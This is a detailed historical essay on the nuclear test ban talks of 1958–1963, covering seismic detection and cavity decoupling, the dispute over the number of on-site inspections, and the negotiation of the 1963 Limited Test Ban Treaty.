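The Berkner Panel examined the theory and calculated an even larger factor, about 700, for a cavity in hard rock. But *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian* reported only that the method could weaken a signal "by a factor of ten or more". The panel had practical evidence for a tenfold reduction, because two Hardtack II shots of about the same yield, Evans and Tamalpais, had differed tenfold in signal without anybody trying to hide either. It also had good reason to be cautious about the theory. Nobody knew how much pressure rock could take before it cracked, and the theory predicted a ground shock about 30 times weaker than open-air explosions had actually produced. The panel called this discrepancy a paradox that should be resolved.

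The size of the hole was a more obvious problem. The panel estimated that one kiloton would need a cavity 33 metres in radius, with a volume of 150,000 cubic metres. The volume grows in proportion to the yield, so 300 kilotons would need 45 million cubic metres. That is a sphere about 440 metres across, large enough for the Empire State Building to stand inside. The cheapest way to make one was to pipe water into an underground salt deposit and pump out the brine. At the panel's rough price of a million dollars a kiloton, the hole would have cost $300 million, and the builders would have had to get rid of nearly 100 million tonnes of salt without anybody noticing. (A deeper cavity could be smaller, because the weight of the rock above helps the walls to resist.)

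By March 1960 the United States had tried the idea with ordinary explosives, in a series called Cowboy. Engineers set off charges of up to 2,000 pounds in two spherical cavities in salt, 12 and 30 feet across. *Concealment of Underground Explosions* (Latter, 1960) reports that a charge packed into salt produced a signal about 120 times stronger than the same charge in a large enough cavity. Latter stood by a factor of 300 for a cavity in salt compared with a bomb packed into Nevada tuff, arguing that a bomb packed into salt would already make a signal two or three times weaker than one packed into tuff.

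Cowboy's other result was more worrying for supporters of a ban. Latter had expected the muffling to disappear if the cavity was too small for the charge, but it faded only gradually. A charge about 15 times too big for its cavity still made a signal 30 times weaker. Latter concluded that a country could cheat by setting off 20 kilotons in a cavity meant for one or two, that cavities of that size already existed, and that the Geneva system would not detect the explosion.

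Gnome then weakened the argument for a factor of 300. It was a three-kiloton bomb packed into salt, and on Latter's reasoning its signal should have been far weaker than that of Logan, a five-kiloton bomb in tuff, but it was significantly stronger. Some of the difference came from the rock between the bombs and the stations, but there was no longer much reason to think that a bomb in salt would give a weak signal. Without the extra factor of two or three that salt was supposed to provide, the best measurement was the factor of 120 from Cowboy, which used chemical charges of less than a ton.

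The nuclear test came later in the 1960s, in a salt deposit in Mississippi. A 5.3-kiloton explosion called Salmon created a cavity about 17 metres in radius, and more than two years later the Americans set off a 0.38-kiloton device called Sterling inside it. The first analysis found a mismatch with the theory, but *Sterling revisited*, a later study of the records, attributes the mismatch to noise in the data and finds almost perfect agreement.

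So the physics was sound, at least for a bomb about a fortieth as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The engineering was much harder than Latter had suggested. In 1962 the planners expected a cavity for a 100-ton explosion to take a year and cost $3.2 million. Per kiloton, that was about 30 times the Berkner Panel's figure. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not started digging, even though they were working openly in their own country. Decoupling was a serious worry for tests of a kiloton or so, but the 300-kiloton secret test was a theoretical limit that nobody was close to reaching.

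### What Project Vela found

The Berkner Panel also recommended spending much more on seismology, and the American government did. Before 1960 the field received about $0.7 million a year in national support. The panel asked for about $18 million a year, and the Defense Department ran the resulting research programme as Project Vela. Its products included a network of about 125 identical seismographs, most of them outside the United States. Until then, seismologists had mostly worked from paper records that rarely left the institution that owned them.

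On 11 October 1961, six stations of the new network and one in Sweden recorded the first Soviet underground nuclear test. In May 1962, several stations recorded a French test in Algeria. Both explosions were fairly large, but the stations detected them from thousands of kilometres away, without help from the testing countries.

Vela also changed the estimate of how many Soviet earthquakes could be mistaken for bombs. Only shallow earthquakes mattered, since nobody could bury a bomb tens of kilometres down. The old estimate, based on earthquake records from 1932 and 1936, was 100 shallow Soviet earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75 (which the Americans then took to equal about 20 kilotons) and 600 above magnitude 4. Better records reduced these figures to about 40 and 170. Analysts expected to identify most of the 40, leaving the 10 to 15 doubtful events a year shown in the table.

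One discouraging result from Vela was that a bomb in alluvium, the loose gravel and sand of a valley floor, made a signal only a seventh as strong as one in tuff, though it would probably leave a crater on the surface. In August 1962 an American panel estimated that the smallest explosion the proposed system could detect would be between 1.5 and 3 kilotons in tuff, but between 10 and 20 kilotons in alluvium.

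The American government was slow to change its position. In March 1962 the *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1962) told the negotiators that a joint study with the British showed no significant change in what each country could detect on its own, and no reason to give up international control. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, advised that autumn that the automatic seismic stations the Soviets had offered could not replace inspections, because so little was known about Soviet earthquakes.

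The method that eventually solved most of the identification problem came slightly too late for the talks. First movements proved very unreliable for telling earthquakes from explosions, even with good instruments. In June 1963 seismologists published a study of more than 100 earthquakes and 35 explosions. Most of the earthquakes produced surface waves 5 to 10 times larger than those of any explosion that shook the ground equally hard in other ways, so analysts could tell the two apart by comparing surface waves with other seismic waves. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s this method was enough to provide the monitoring that Washington had wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the 170 posts. The Berkner Panel had already reported a difference between the surface waves of earthquakes and explosions in January 1959, based on a preliminary study of a few records.

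### How far politics shaped the science

American, Soviet and British scientists met again in Geneva in November and December 1959 to discuss the Hardtack data. In *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, Barth used the verbatim records and found that every scientist took his own country's side on the disputed questions, including the merits of the American seismograph.

The Soviet scientists wanted to leave out readings taken between 1,100 and 2,500 km from a test, where layers deep in the earth weaken the waves. The Americans insisted on using every reading. As a result the Soviet side gave Blanca a magnitude of 5.1 and the American side 4.8. From such differences they drew two formulas for the magnitude that an explosion of Y kilotons would produce:

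- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

For a 20-kiloton bomb the formulas give nearly the same magnitude, 4.95 and 5.07. For one kiloton they give 3.65 and 4.2, so the number of earthquakes that could be mistaken for a test depended on which formula was used. The 1958 conference had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans now said 25,000. The Soviet delegation said 7,400 and later reduced it to 3,000.

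Later measurements at the Nevada site put a one-kiloton explosion at magnitude 3.92, halfway between the two formulas. About 7,500 earthquakes a year exceed magnitude 4, so the original estimate of 10,000 was closer than either side's final figure. At the main Soviet test site, where the rock is harder, one kiloton produces a magnitude of about 4.45, higher than even the Soviet scientists claimed.

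Both delegations made mistakes that helped their governments. The Soviet scientists trusted first movements too much. When Latter and Bethe presented the theory that a large cavity would weaken the signal from a test, one Soviet seismologist said it would have essentially no effect, and another suggested it might strengthen the signal. The Soviets eventually accepted the theory but did not concede that it could work in practice. The Americans were right about cavity physics and first movements, but they overestimated the number of earthquakes and the ease of hiding a large test.

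Barth finds no evidence that either side argued things it did not believe. Some of the American evidence also came from supporters of a ban, such as Bethe. The governments had more influence over which questions their scientists could ask. Washington told its delegation to revise the 1958 estimates using the new data, while Fedorov's main aim was to protect the 1958 report, which he treated almost as a legal text. When the Americans argued that their seismographs met its specifications, he reminded them that the Bible had also been interpreted in many ways. Government influence probably limited the Soviet scientists more than the Americans, who could at least disagree about whether a ban was a good idea. But the American mistakes did more damage to the talks, because Washington refused to sign until it was satisfied with the monitoring.

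Moscow could have corrected one of those mistakes. On 3 March 1960 Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia, in Central Asia, and reported that it had shaken the ground as much as a five-kiloton explosion would have under Rainier conditions. Richards and Zavales think this was about right. It was an early sign that a small bomb would be easier to detect in the Soviet Union than in Nevada. Latter refused to accept the report because it came without "confirmatory details". Full records might not have persuaded him, but Bethe and other American supporters of a ban could have checked them.

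## Why did the talks stall over the number of inspections?

On 31 October 1958, the American, British and Soviet governments opened a conference in Geneva on ending nuclear tests. Within a year they were discussing an inspection quota, a fixed number of on-site inspections allowed in each country each year, but they never agreed on the number. By the spring of 1963 the United States wanted seven a year in the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union would allow two or three. The gap was only four or five inspections, but the two governments also hadn't fully settled who would inspect and who could stop an inspection, which they had argued about since 1958.

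### Who would run the system

The Soviet delegation began with a draft treaty based on the control posts the Conference of Experts had recommended that summer. By March 1959 the three governments had agreed on seven articles, most of them uncontroversial.

Moscow and the Western governments disagreed about who would work at the posts. Moscow wanted each country to staff the posts on its territory mainly with its own citizens. The Western governments feared that a host government's technicians could tamper with the records, so they wanted half the staff to come from the other nuclear side and half from neutral countries. With about 30 specialists at each of 15 to 20 posts, the Western plan would have put 450 to 600 foreigners in the Soviet Union permanently.

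They also disagreed about voting. A control commission would run the posts and send out inspectors, and the Soviet Union wanted it to act only unanimously, which would have given Moscow a veto over visits to its own territory. A veto over inspections was more damaging than the veto over punishment at issue in the Baruch Plan, because the other states might never find out about a violation.

The Soviet Union wanted temporary inspection teams drawn from citizens of the country under inspection, so Soviet citizens would have investigated suspected Soviet tests. The West wanted permanent inspectors who worked for the commission. The two sides also disagreed about which events would justify a visit. In late 1959 Soviet scientists agreed that seismic readings should decide, but they attached conditions that Western delegates considered too strict. The Gnome shot later showed that such conditions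 could exempt a real nuclear explosion from inspection.

### Macmillan's quota

In February 1959, Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, suggested avoiding these arguments by having each nuclear power accept a set number of inspections a year. The other side could choose which suspicious events to inspect, so the commission would not need to vote on each inspection and no country could veto one. The host government would also know in advance the limit on what foreigners could see.

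Khrushchev took up the idea, and by the end of April the Soviet delegation in Geneva had formally proposed it. In *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, Eisenhower (1959) agreed to explore the proposal but still wanted Moscow to give up the veto. He noted Khrushchev's understanding that the inspections "would not be numerous" and replied that their number should bear an "appropriate relationship to scientific facts and detection capabilities".

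Eisenhower and Khrushchev disagreed about what the quota was for. Eisenhower wanted to base the number on the earthquake record, so a country with more unexplained tremors would receive more visits. Khrushchev wanted the governments to negotiate the number politically. On this view, a few visits would be enough to make a government afraid of getting caught, and any more would serve intelligence services. Soviet officials privately suggested three a year.

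| When | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A number based on seismic data | Three, suggested privately |
| February–March 1960 | About 20 | A number set by political agreement |
| Spring 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 to autumn 1962 | 12 to 20 | None |
| November 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Spring 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| 15 July 1963 | Open to a comprehensive ban with inspections | None |

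### The near-agreement of 1960

On 11 February 1960 James Wadsworth, the chief American delegate, proposed a treaty that would ban only the tests the control system could verify. It covered underground explosions above magnitude 4.75 and allowed roughly 20 inspections a year in each country.

Semyon Tsarapkin, his Soviet counterpart, accepted most of this on 19 March. He asked that all three governments also promise not to conduct smaller underground tests for four or five years, and he insisted on a political quota. Eisenhower and Macmillan then met at Camp David and offered a promise of about a year, starting once the treaty was signed and a joint research programme on detecting small tests was under way. The Soviet government responded favourably.

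By April the two sides had agreed on a threshold and on the principle of a quota, and both accepted some halt to smaller tests. They had not settled how long the halt would last or how many inspections there would be, and supporters of a ban hoped the leaders would settle both at the Paris summit in May. After the U-2 incident wrecked the summit, the Soviet Union withdrew from the joint research, and the Geneva talks continued until December with little progress.

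Macmillan later told Kennedy that the failure was "all the fault of the American 'big hole' obsession". He meant that the Americans had asked for so many inspections because they feared the Soviet Union would hide tests in large cavities. He had a point about the cavities, but the Soviet Union walked out of the Paris summit over an American spy plane. If the Americans had asked for fewer inspections in February, the leaders might have had more to sign in Paris, though probably not before the plane was shot down on 1 May.

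Eisenhower would also have faced opposition at home. In December 1959 Harold Brown, a physicist who had helped calculate how many posts the system needed, sent a telegram to John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. According to *Arms Control and Disarmament*, the State Department's catalogue of its papers, Brown reported that foolproof detection was impossible and that the United States should resume testing. The following spring, McCone and Clinton Anderson, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, argued that the Soviet proposal could not prevent secret tests, but Senator Hubert Humphrey saw it as a clear step towards agreement.

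### The troika

When the conference resumed in March 1961, Arthur Dean, the new head of the American delegation, again asked for 20 inspections. The Soviet Union offered three. It also made a new demand about who would run the control system. The draft treaty put a single administrator in charge, but the Soviet Union wanted three people, one from the West, one from the Soviet side and one from the non-aligned countries, who could act only if they all agreed. Diplomats called this a "troika", after the Russian carriage drawn by three horses.

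Khrushchev said he had once been willing to accept a United Nations commission, but that the UN's recent conduct in the Congo had convinced him it was biased. A control system run by outsiders would subject Soviet defence "to the will of a third party", according to a State Department summary of the documents. His suspicion may have been sincere, but the troika brought back the veto that the quota was meant to make unnecessary. The Soviet member could have refused to send a team even if the Americans had visits left.

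In May Robert Kennedy, the President's brother, proposed 15 inspections through a secret contact in Soviet intelligence, and Khrushchev refused. At the Vienna summit in June Khrushchev said that more than three would amount to espionage. He regarded three as a large concession because other Soviet officials wanted an even less intrusive system. He resented the American response. "Hold out a finger to them," he later told his son, and "they chop off your whole hand."

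The Soviet Union resumed testing at the end of August 1961. On 28 November, according to Dean's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963), it flatly rejected on-site inspection, which it had previously accepted. The Americans then stopped proposing numbers of inspections, because they saw no point in discussing a number until Moscow agreed to allow any.

American motives were mixed too. In the spring of 1962 the British proposed a plan with fewer inspections than the American one, and Moscow rejected that plan too. According to the State Department summary, Kennedy had been fairly sure it would, and had wondered whether to support the plan and let the Soviet Union take the blame.

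The Americans made concessions. Their draft treaty of 27 August 1962 let each country staff its own control posts under international supervision, and it required fewer posts in the Soviet Union than the 19 or 21 they had previously wanted. Their main remaining condition was that inspections be obligatory. Once the commission's executive officer certified an event as unidentified, he would have the right to send a team. A government that refused an obligatory inspection would openly break the treaty, but if inspections took place only by invitation, as Soviet diplomats suggested that autumn, it could refuse without breaking the treaty.

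### What did Dean tell Kuznetsov?

In late October and November 1962, Dean talked in New York with Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister. On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that the Soviet Union would accept two or three inspections a year. He had the impression that Dean had said the United States would accept between two and four. Kennedy replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that the only number Dean had mentioned was eight to ten, already well below the earlier American figure of twelve to twenty.

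Dean gave his own account to William Foster, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, in February. He wrote that in the first conversation Kuznetsov asked whether he could accept two or three stations and two or three "invitational" inspections, and he answered "emphatically no". At the second meeting, just after the American elections, Kuznetsov read out a memorandum from Khrushchev asking for the same numbers, and reminded Dean that Dean had earlier spoken of a "small" number. Dean explained that, at one inspection for every five unidentified events, "small" meant 12 inspections a year if the Soviet Union had 60 such events, the most that Soviet scientists had claimed, and 20 if the American scientists were right and it had 100. Better research allowed the United States to come down to eight or ten, he said, but not to two or three. Kuznetsov replied, "then there can be no agreement."

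Dean's account comes from one side and dates from after the dispute had become public. According to the State Department summary, the talks were supposed to be informal and had no interpreter, and Dean's aide confirmed his figures. The summary also says Dean required only two of his eight to ten inspections to be in areas without earthquakes, and a listener could have mistaken that two for the total. The two men were also using the same numbers for seismic stations as for inspections. American officials had used vague language before. That autumn, Kennedy had asked for "a modest number of on-site inspections" in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*.

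Even if the misunderstanding was genuine, it probably did not produce the Soviet offer. According to Dean, Kuznetsov arrived with Khrushchev's offer of two or three inspections already in writing. The Soviet Union had also suggested three in 1959 and 1961. The misunderstanding mattered because Khrushchev thought, or could claim, that he had accepted American terms and Washington had then demanded more. He told Kennedy on 7 January that inspection was not really necessary and that he was agreeing to it only for the sake of a settlement.

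### What would three, seven or twenty inspections have caught?

At a White House meeting on 18 February 1963, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara agreed that there were about 60 suspicious events a year. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963), he thought six, or eight to ten, inspections would give a high enough probability of preventing a significant test.

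Suppose five of the 60 events were secret tests, the other 55 were earthquakes, and the Americans chose three to inspect at random. The chance of all three visits going to earthquakes would be 55/60 × 54/59 × 53/58, or 77 percent, which leaves a 23 percent chance of reaching at least one test site.

| | 3 inspections | 7 inspections | 20 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among 60 events | 23% | 47% | 88% |
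| Analysts first rule out 40 of the earthquakes | 60% | 92% | 100% |
| Random choice, but inspectors recognise a test site only half the time | 12% | 26% | 60% |
| Analysts rule out 40, and inspectors recognise a test site half the time | 34% | 63% | 97% |

The first two rows give the chance of visiting a test site, and the last two the chance of recognising one.

How well sites are chosen and inspected matters as much as the number of visits. Seven poor inspections would do only slightly better than three perfect ones, and three inspections guided by good analysis would beat seven random ones. McNamara's six would have only a 42 percent chance of catching a violation if sites were chosen at random, so he must have assumed that analysts would do much better than that, or that the risk of exposure would be enough to deter Moscow.

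A quota also has to last all year. Dean told Kuznetsov that with only two or three inspections "there would really only be one", because the United States would never use the last one and leave the Soviet Union free to test. Dean exaggerated, but keeping one of three inspections in reserve would cut the chance of reaching a test site from 23 percent to 16 percent.

The chance of catching a violation also depends on the number of secret tests. With a single test among 60 events, three inspections would have a 5 percent chance of reaching it and seven would have a 12 percent chance. In 1963 the United States considered this acceptable because one test would gain the Soviet Union little, while a series would run too great a risk of exposure. McCone, by then the director of the CIA, disagreed because he thought the Soviet Union could spread a series over several places, escape detection and learn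 something useful about weapons. Scattering the tests would help against analysts looking for a suspicious cluster, though not against inspectors who chose events at random.

Dean's rule of one inspection for every five events makes sense in these terms. If five of the events were tests, the chance of inspecting at least one of them would be about 68 percent, whether there were 60 events and 12 inspections or 100 events and 20 inspections. With only three inspections, the chance would be 23 percent among 60 events but 14 percent among 100. So the Americans had a good argument for tying the number of inspections to the earthquake record.

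The same rule could also have supported the Soviet number. Applied to the 10 to 15 doubtful events a year that American research had found above magnitude 4.75, it would have given two or three inspections. But by then the United States had dropped the 1960 threshold and wanted to ban every underground test, so the system had to deal with smaller and more common tremors. At the February meeting, Adrian Fisher, the acting head of the arms control agency, said the system's limit would be magnitude 4.2 at first, and later 4.0 or possibly 3.8. Bringing back the threshold might have closed the gap in numbers, but it would have left the smaller tests legal.

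### The talks of 1963

American and Soviet officials met ten times in New York and Washington between 14 and 31 January 1963, and British officials joined them from the fifth meeting. According to the U.S. State Department, the Soviet delegates handed over a list of 73 seismic stations in their country, and the two sides exchanged background noise data and proposed sites for automatic stations.

The two sides also disagreed about where to put the automatic stations. Khrushchev had offered three, but Kennedy objected that they were outside the areas with the most earthquakes, where they would have been most useful for identifying events. He wanted stations near Kamchatka and Tashkent, and Khrushchev agreed to move two of them. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Negotiating the Limited Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet side asked to put its own stations in the United States near Los Alamos, a weapons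 laboratory, and near Hanford and Savannah River, which made material for bombs. Moscow may have wanted to show Washington what it was like to have foreign instruments near secret sites, or it may have wanted to learn something from the instruments.

Kennedy also addressed espionage in his letter. He would accept any reasonable security measures on the way to a site, provided the inspectors could confirm where they were and search a limited area freely. Khrushchev wanted to restrict visits to earthquake regions. Kennedy refused because a tremor in a place that normally has none would be especially suspicious. He admitted that such a place might be next to a sensitive military installation, but thought they could find some arrangement for that.

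The Americans wanted to settle what inspectors could do before discussing how many inspections to allow. James Goodby worked on the test ban for the arms control agency. He says in interviews published by ADST, an archive of diplomatic oral history, that if the Soviet Union had described an inspection that let the team do its job, Washington could have shown Congress why fewer would be enough. The Soviet delegates would not discuss what inspectors could do and insisted on three inspections. As the table shows, the American order made sense, since nobody could judge the value of three inspections without knowing how good they would be. But a Soviet official could reasonably fear that once he had described the inspections in detail, Washington would still ask for eight.

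The Soviet Union ended the private meetings on 31 January and returned the dispute to the 18-nation disarmament conference in Geneva. American officials thought the Soviets still wanted a treaty and were hoping the other countries would press Washington for better terms. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, a student newspaper article from that March, describes the number of inspections the United States sought falling to ten and "finally to seven". In April the American and British ambassadors took Khrushchev a new plan for resolving the inspection dispute. The Press' *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* (1963) called the dispute "the principal bar" to a treaty, but reported that the ambassadors had not discussed a specific number of inspections with him.

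### Would an agreed number have been enough?

Two American guesses suggest that the governments might have agreed on five inspections. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, apparently thought that the Soviets would "never go above 5", according to notes of the February meeting. Goodby thought that the Americans could perhaps have accepted five if the inspections were good enough. But Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, did not want to reopen the question of numbers.

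A treaty with five inspections would have needed two thirds of the votes in the Senate. Goodby says that the Senate was not enthusiastic about a comprehensive ban and was unlikely to ratify one with only three inspections. Five might have done better, but the administration was divided. McNamara was satisfied with the probabilities. Glenn Seaborg, who had replaced McCone at the Atomic Energy Commission, hoped for a comprehensive ban, according to a catalogue summary of his book *Kennedy, Khrushchev, and the test ban*. But General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted at the February meeting that the system would record a test, locate it and lead inspectors to a firm conclusion. He also raised the need to test weapons for reliability, an objection that no number of inspections could have met.

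Arms Control Wonk finds that the Joint Chiefs' position hardened as a treaty became more likely, and that Taylor backtracked at a White House meeting on 9 July. McNamara later recalled that some in the military had warned of Soviet tests behind the moon (Kimball and Boese, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*). Opponents who worried about that would not have dropped their objections in exchange for two or four more inspections. A treaty could easily have drawn the 34 Senate votes needed to defeat it if Taylor, McCone and the weapons scientists had testified against it.

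It is harder to judge how the Soviet government would have behaved. Fear of espionage only partly explains why it offered so few inspections. Most Soviet earthquakes occurred near the edges of the country, around Kamchatka, the Pamir mountains and the Turkish border, and Soviet officials could have escorted each team to its site. A few such visits would have revealed much less than the aerial photographs Eisenhower had wanted. Khrushchev may have worried more about what the Americans would ask for next than about spying.

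The Soviet government also had military reasons to continue testing. In late 1961 Tsarapkin justified the new Soviet tests by saying that the United States was ahead in weapons development. The Soviet Union had carried out its first underground test only that October, four years after Rainier, so a comprehensive ban would have ended its underground testing when the Americans had much more experience. The American lead could also have been a reason to accept a ban, since a ban would have stopped the Americans from extending it.

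When Averell Harriman arrived in Moscow on 15 July 1963 with instructions to seek the broadest ban he could get, Khrushchev refused even one inspection. According to Kimball and Boese, he said American promises not to spy were like a cat's promise to eat the mice in a room but leave the bacon. Carl Kaysen, a member of the delegation, tried to telephone Soviet geophysicists he knew, whom Moscow would have needed to discuss underground tests, but nobody answered. Goodby thinks Khrushchev felt "burned" by the American reaction to his earlier offer of three inspections.

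If that is right, the best chance of a deal in 1963 came in January and February, because the Soviet offer was gone by July. Accepting three inspections might have produced a signed treaty, but Kennedy would then have needed the Senate to ratify it, which Goodby did not expect. The spring of 1960 was a better opportunity, because the threshold made the verification problem smaller and Moscow had accepted most of the American plan. But Eisenhower would have had to lower the number of inspections from 20 in an election year, with McCone and the chairman of the congressional atomic energy committee already opposed.

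## How did the 1963 treaty do without inspection?

The Limited Test Ban Treaty needed no inspectors because the three governments left out underground tests, the only kind for which the United States still demanded inspections. Once they had agreed to leave those tests out, they finished the text in ten days. The idea was more than four years old, and the Soviet Union had already refused it three times.

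### The offers Moscow refused

John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, opposed a wider test ban but was the first American official to press for a partial one. In January 1959 he urged Dulles to propose banning atmospheric tests and to let underground testing continue until someone found a way to verify a ban on it. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified documents (Burr and Montford 2003), Dulles thought this politically impossible because the Russians could break off the talks and the United States would be blamed. Macmillan feared that any permitted testing would leave a loophole for new nuclear powers. But the Soviet delegates were still demanding a veto over inspections, and in late March American officials agreed to offer something close to McCone's plan if the Soviets persisted.

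In his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* of 13 April, Eisenhower (1959) suggested banning tests in the atmosphere up to a height of 50 km while the negotiators continued to argue about the rest. He pointed out that this would not need "the automatic on-site inspection which has created the major stumbling block".

| Date | Western offer | International controls | Soviet answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1959 | No tests in the atmosphere up to 50 km | A simplified control system, with no automatic on-site inspection | Refusal; Moscow wanted a ban on all tests |
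| September 1961 | No tests in the atmosphere that produce fallout, starting at once | None | Refusal |
| August 1962 | A treaty against tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water | None | Refusal |
| July 1963 | The 1962 draft again | None | Acceptance, after changes |

Kennedy and Macmillan made the second offer on 3 September 1961, days after the Soviet Union had resumed testing. An American chronology published by ICAAD, a human rights organisation, records that Khrushchev called it a "dishonest deal". He argued that the Americans had been preparing to test underground and would keep improving their weapons that way, and that France would share its results with the rest of NATO. He had a point about underground testing, because the Soviet Union had not yet done any and would have given up more than the Americans.

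James Goodby, the arms control official who later described the failed talks over the quota, wrote most of the 1962 draft. He told ADST that by early 1962 he no longer expected a comprehensive ban. That summer he and Thomas Pickering, a junior colleague, prepared two treaties, one comprehensive and one limited, and worked through five drafts of the limited one with the British before the Pentagon saw it. On 27 August the Western delegations presented both treaties in Geneva and told the Soviets to choose one, but the Soviets accepted neither.

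### Why Khrushchev changed his mind

Khrushchev rejected a limited ban until the late spring of 1963. In mid-June he mentioned the possibility to Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister, and on 2 July he offered it publicly in East Berlin. In that speech, quoted in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, he said that the Soviet Union had proposed such a ban before, and that the Western powers had blocked it with conditions that "envisaged large-scale inspection of our territory". The Western offer of 1959 did include an international control system, though a reduced one. The offers of 1961 and 1962 did not, and he had refused those too.

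The most obvious change since 1961 was the amount of testing the Soviet Union had done. It set off 31 nuclear explosions over three months in autumn 1961, according to the JFK Library, and the two superpowers together tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. On 15 July 1963, Khrushchev told Averell Harriman, the American negotiator, that there had been enough tests and that it was hardly necessary to continue them. The CIA's *DCI Briefing to Joint Chiefs of Staff* (1963), given two weeks later, partly supports him. It put the Soviet Union ahead of the United States in explosive power for a given weight in very large bombs, and about level between 2 and 10 megatons.

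Washington, however, had not believed that the Soviets were finished testing. In his speech at American University on 10 June, Kennedy promised not to test in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. One reason for the promise, according to the same August memorandum, was that his officials expected another Soviet series soon and could not start their own until the summer of 1964. Khrushchev may therefore have given up some tests that his scientists wanted in return for stopping an American series that was only a year away.

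The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 only partly explains the treaty. Kennedy and Khrushchev both wrote afterwards that they wanted progress on nuclear weapons. But in December Khrushchev offered two or three inspections for a comprehensive ban, and he kept refusing a limited ban for another six months. The crisis made him want an agreement, and the failure of the inspection talks probably determined that it would be a limited one.

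Harriman thought Khrushchev's main reason for wanting the treaty was China. In a *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, he reported on 18 July that Khrushchev was preoccupied above all with his battle with the Chinese Communists for leadership of the world movement. Harriman reasoned that if nearly every country signed and China refused, China would be isolated on an issue that poorer countries felt strongly about. Yuri Zhukov, the foreign editor of Pravda, had similarly told him that "all 130 countries" should join and that pressure on Peking would then be extremely great. The timing fits, since Deng Xiaoping was in Moscow that month attacking Soviet policy. But Harriman considered the theory too vague to affect his tactics, and his evidence was a conversation with a journalist and Khrushchev's interest in getting France to join.

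Public worry about fallout helps explain why a partial ban was worth having, but it cannot explain why Khrushchev moved in 1963, because the worry had existed since the 1950s. He told Harriman that a ban would satisfy people that nobody would contaminate the atmosphere further, and called this a "big thing indeed". He also said the ban would not stop the arms race, because both sides could keep building weapons.

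Khrushchev probably gave up little by accepting a limited ban once the tests were finished, and the quarrel with China probably made the ban useful to him. Goodby adds that Kennedy's June promise reassured Khrushchev after the dispute over the three inspections. Nearly all of this evidence comes from Americans guessing at Soviet motives, or from what Khrushchev chose to tell them.

### Ten days in Moscow

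On 10 July Kennedy instructed Harriman to seek a ban in three environments if he could not get a comprehensive one. He also told him to press the connection between a test ban and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Harriman had not been hopeful. At a meeting on 13 June he had called the test ban "merely a star on the stage of events", and others there doubted that a partial ban would do much to stop new countries from getting the bomb.

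Harriman's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* records the first meeting, which lasted more than three hours. Lord Hailsham, the science minister, represented Britain. Khrushchev refused any inspection but would still accept automatic seismic stations. Harriman answered Khrushchev's remark about the cat and the bacon by suggesting that somebody stay in the room. Khrushchev replied that the cat would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head. Hailsham proposed that scientists from the three countries meet to narrow their disagreement over underground tests, but Khrushchev saw no point in that if the treaty left those tests out.

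Later in the same conversation, Khrushchev offered to admit Western inspectors to railway junctions, airfields, ports and main roads, in return for Soviet inspectors in the West. This was the Soviet plan of 1955 against surprise attack. Harriman asked whether the plan would cover missile bases, and he said no, because missiles did not move and so could not be concentrated.

Each side handed over a draft. The Soviet draft named France, which was not taking part in the talks, and Khrushchev agreed to drop the reference. When Harriman raised China, Khrushchev looked around the table and asked where it was. Burr and Montford write that Kennedy had told Harriman to find out whether Moscow might join in acting against the Chinese nuclear programme, but Khrushchev did not take up Harriman's hints. He argued that the Chinese would be "more restrained" once they had the bomb.

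The Soviets wanted a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact alongside the test ban. Andrei Gromyko raised it on 17 July, and Harriman answered that any such pact would have to protect Western access to West Berlin. Gromyko said he found this answer greatly disappointing, and Harriman cabled that evening that long arguments might lie ahead. Gromyko eventually agreed that the test ban would not depend on the pact, and the Americans accepted the Soviet wording about the pact in the final communiqué.

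The Western draft became the basis of the treaty, and two of its clauses caused most of the disagreement. One would have allowed peaceful nuclear explosions in the banned environments if the parties agreed to them. The other let a country withdraw from the treaty, and Harriman said Kennedy needed it to win over the Senate. In a second *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, Harriman reported that Gromyko appeared ready to accept the withdrawal clause if the Americans gave up the one on peaceful explosions, and the two sides agreed to that trade.

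They argued for several more days about the wording. The Soviet version of the withdrawal clause was so broad that Washington, in the *Telegram From the Department of State*, called the result a "totally illusory arrangement" that any party could cancel on 90 days' notice for any reason. On 18 July George Ball, the under secretary of state, reminded Kennedy that Moscow had used much the same justification when it resumed testing in 1961, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with President Kennedy, July 18*. The negotiators initialled the treaty on 25 July.

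### What the text requires

The treaty has five short articles, and the American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement by the Heads of Delegations* (1963) gives the text. Article I forbids each party to test nuclear weapons in the air, in space or under water, and extends the ban to "any other nuclear explosion" there. The ban covers other explosions because of the bargain over peaceful uses. Ball told Kennedy that without extra controls it was hard to tell a peaceful explosion from a weapons test. Soviet delegates had made the same argument to the Americans about Antarctica four years earlier.

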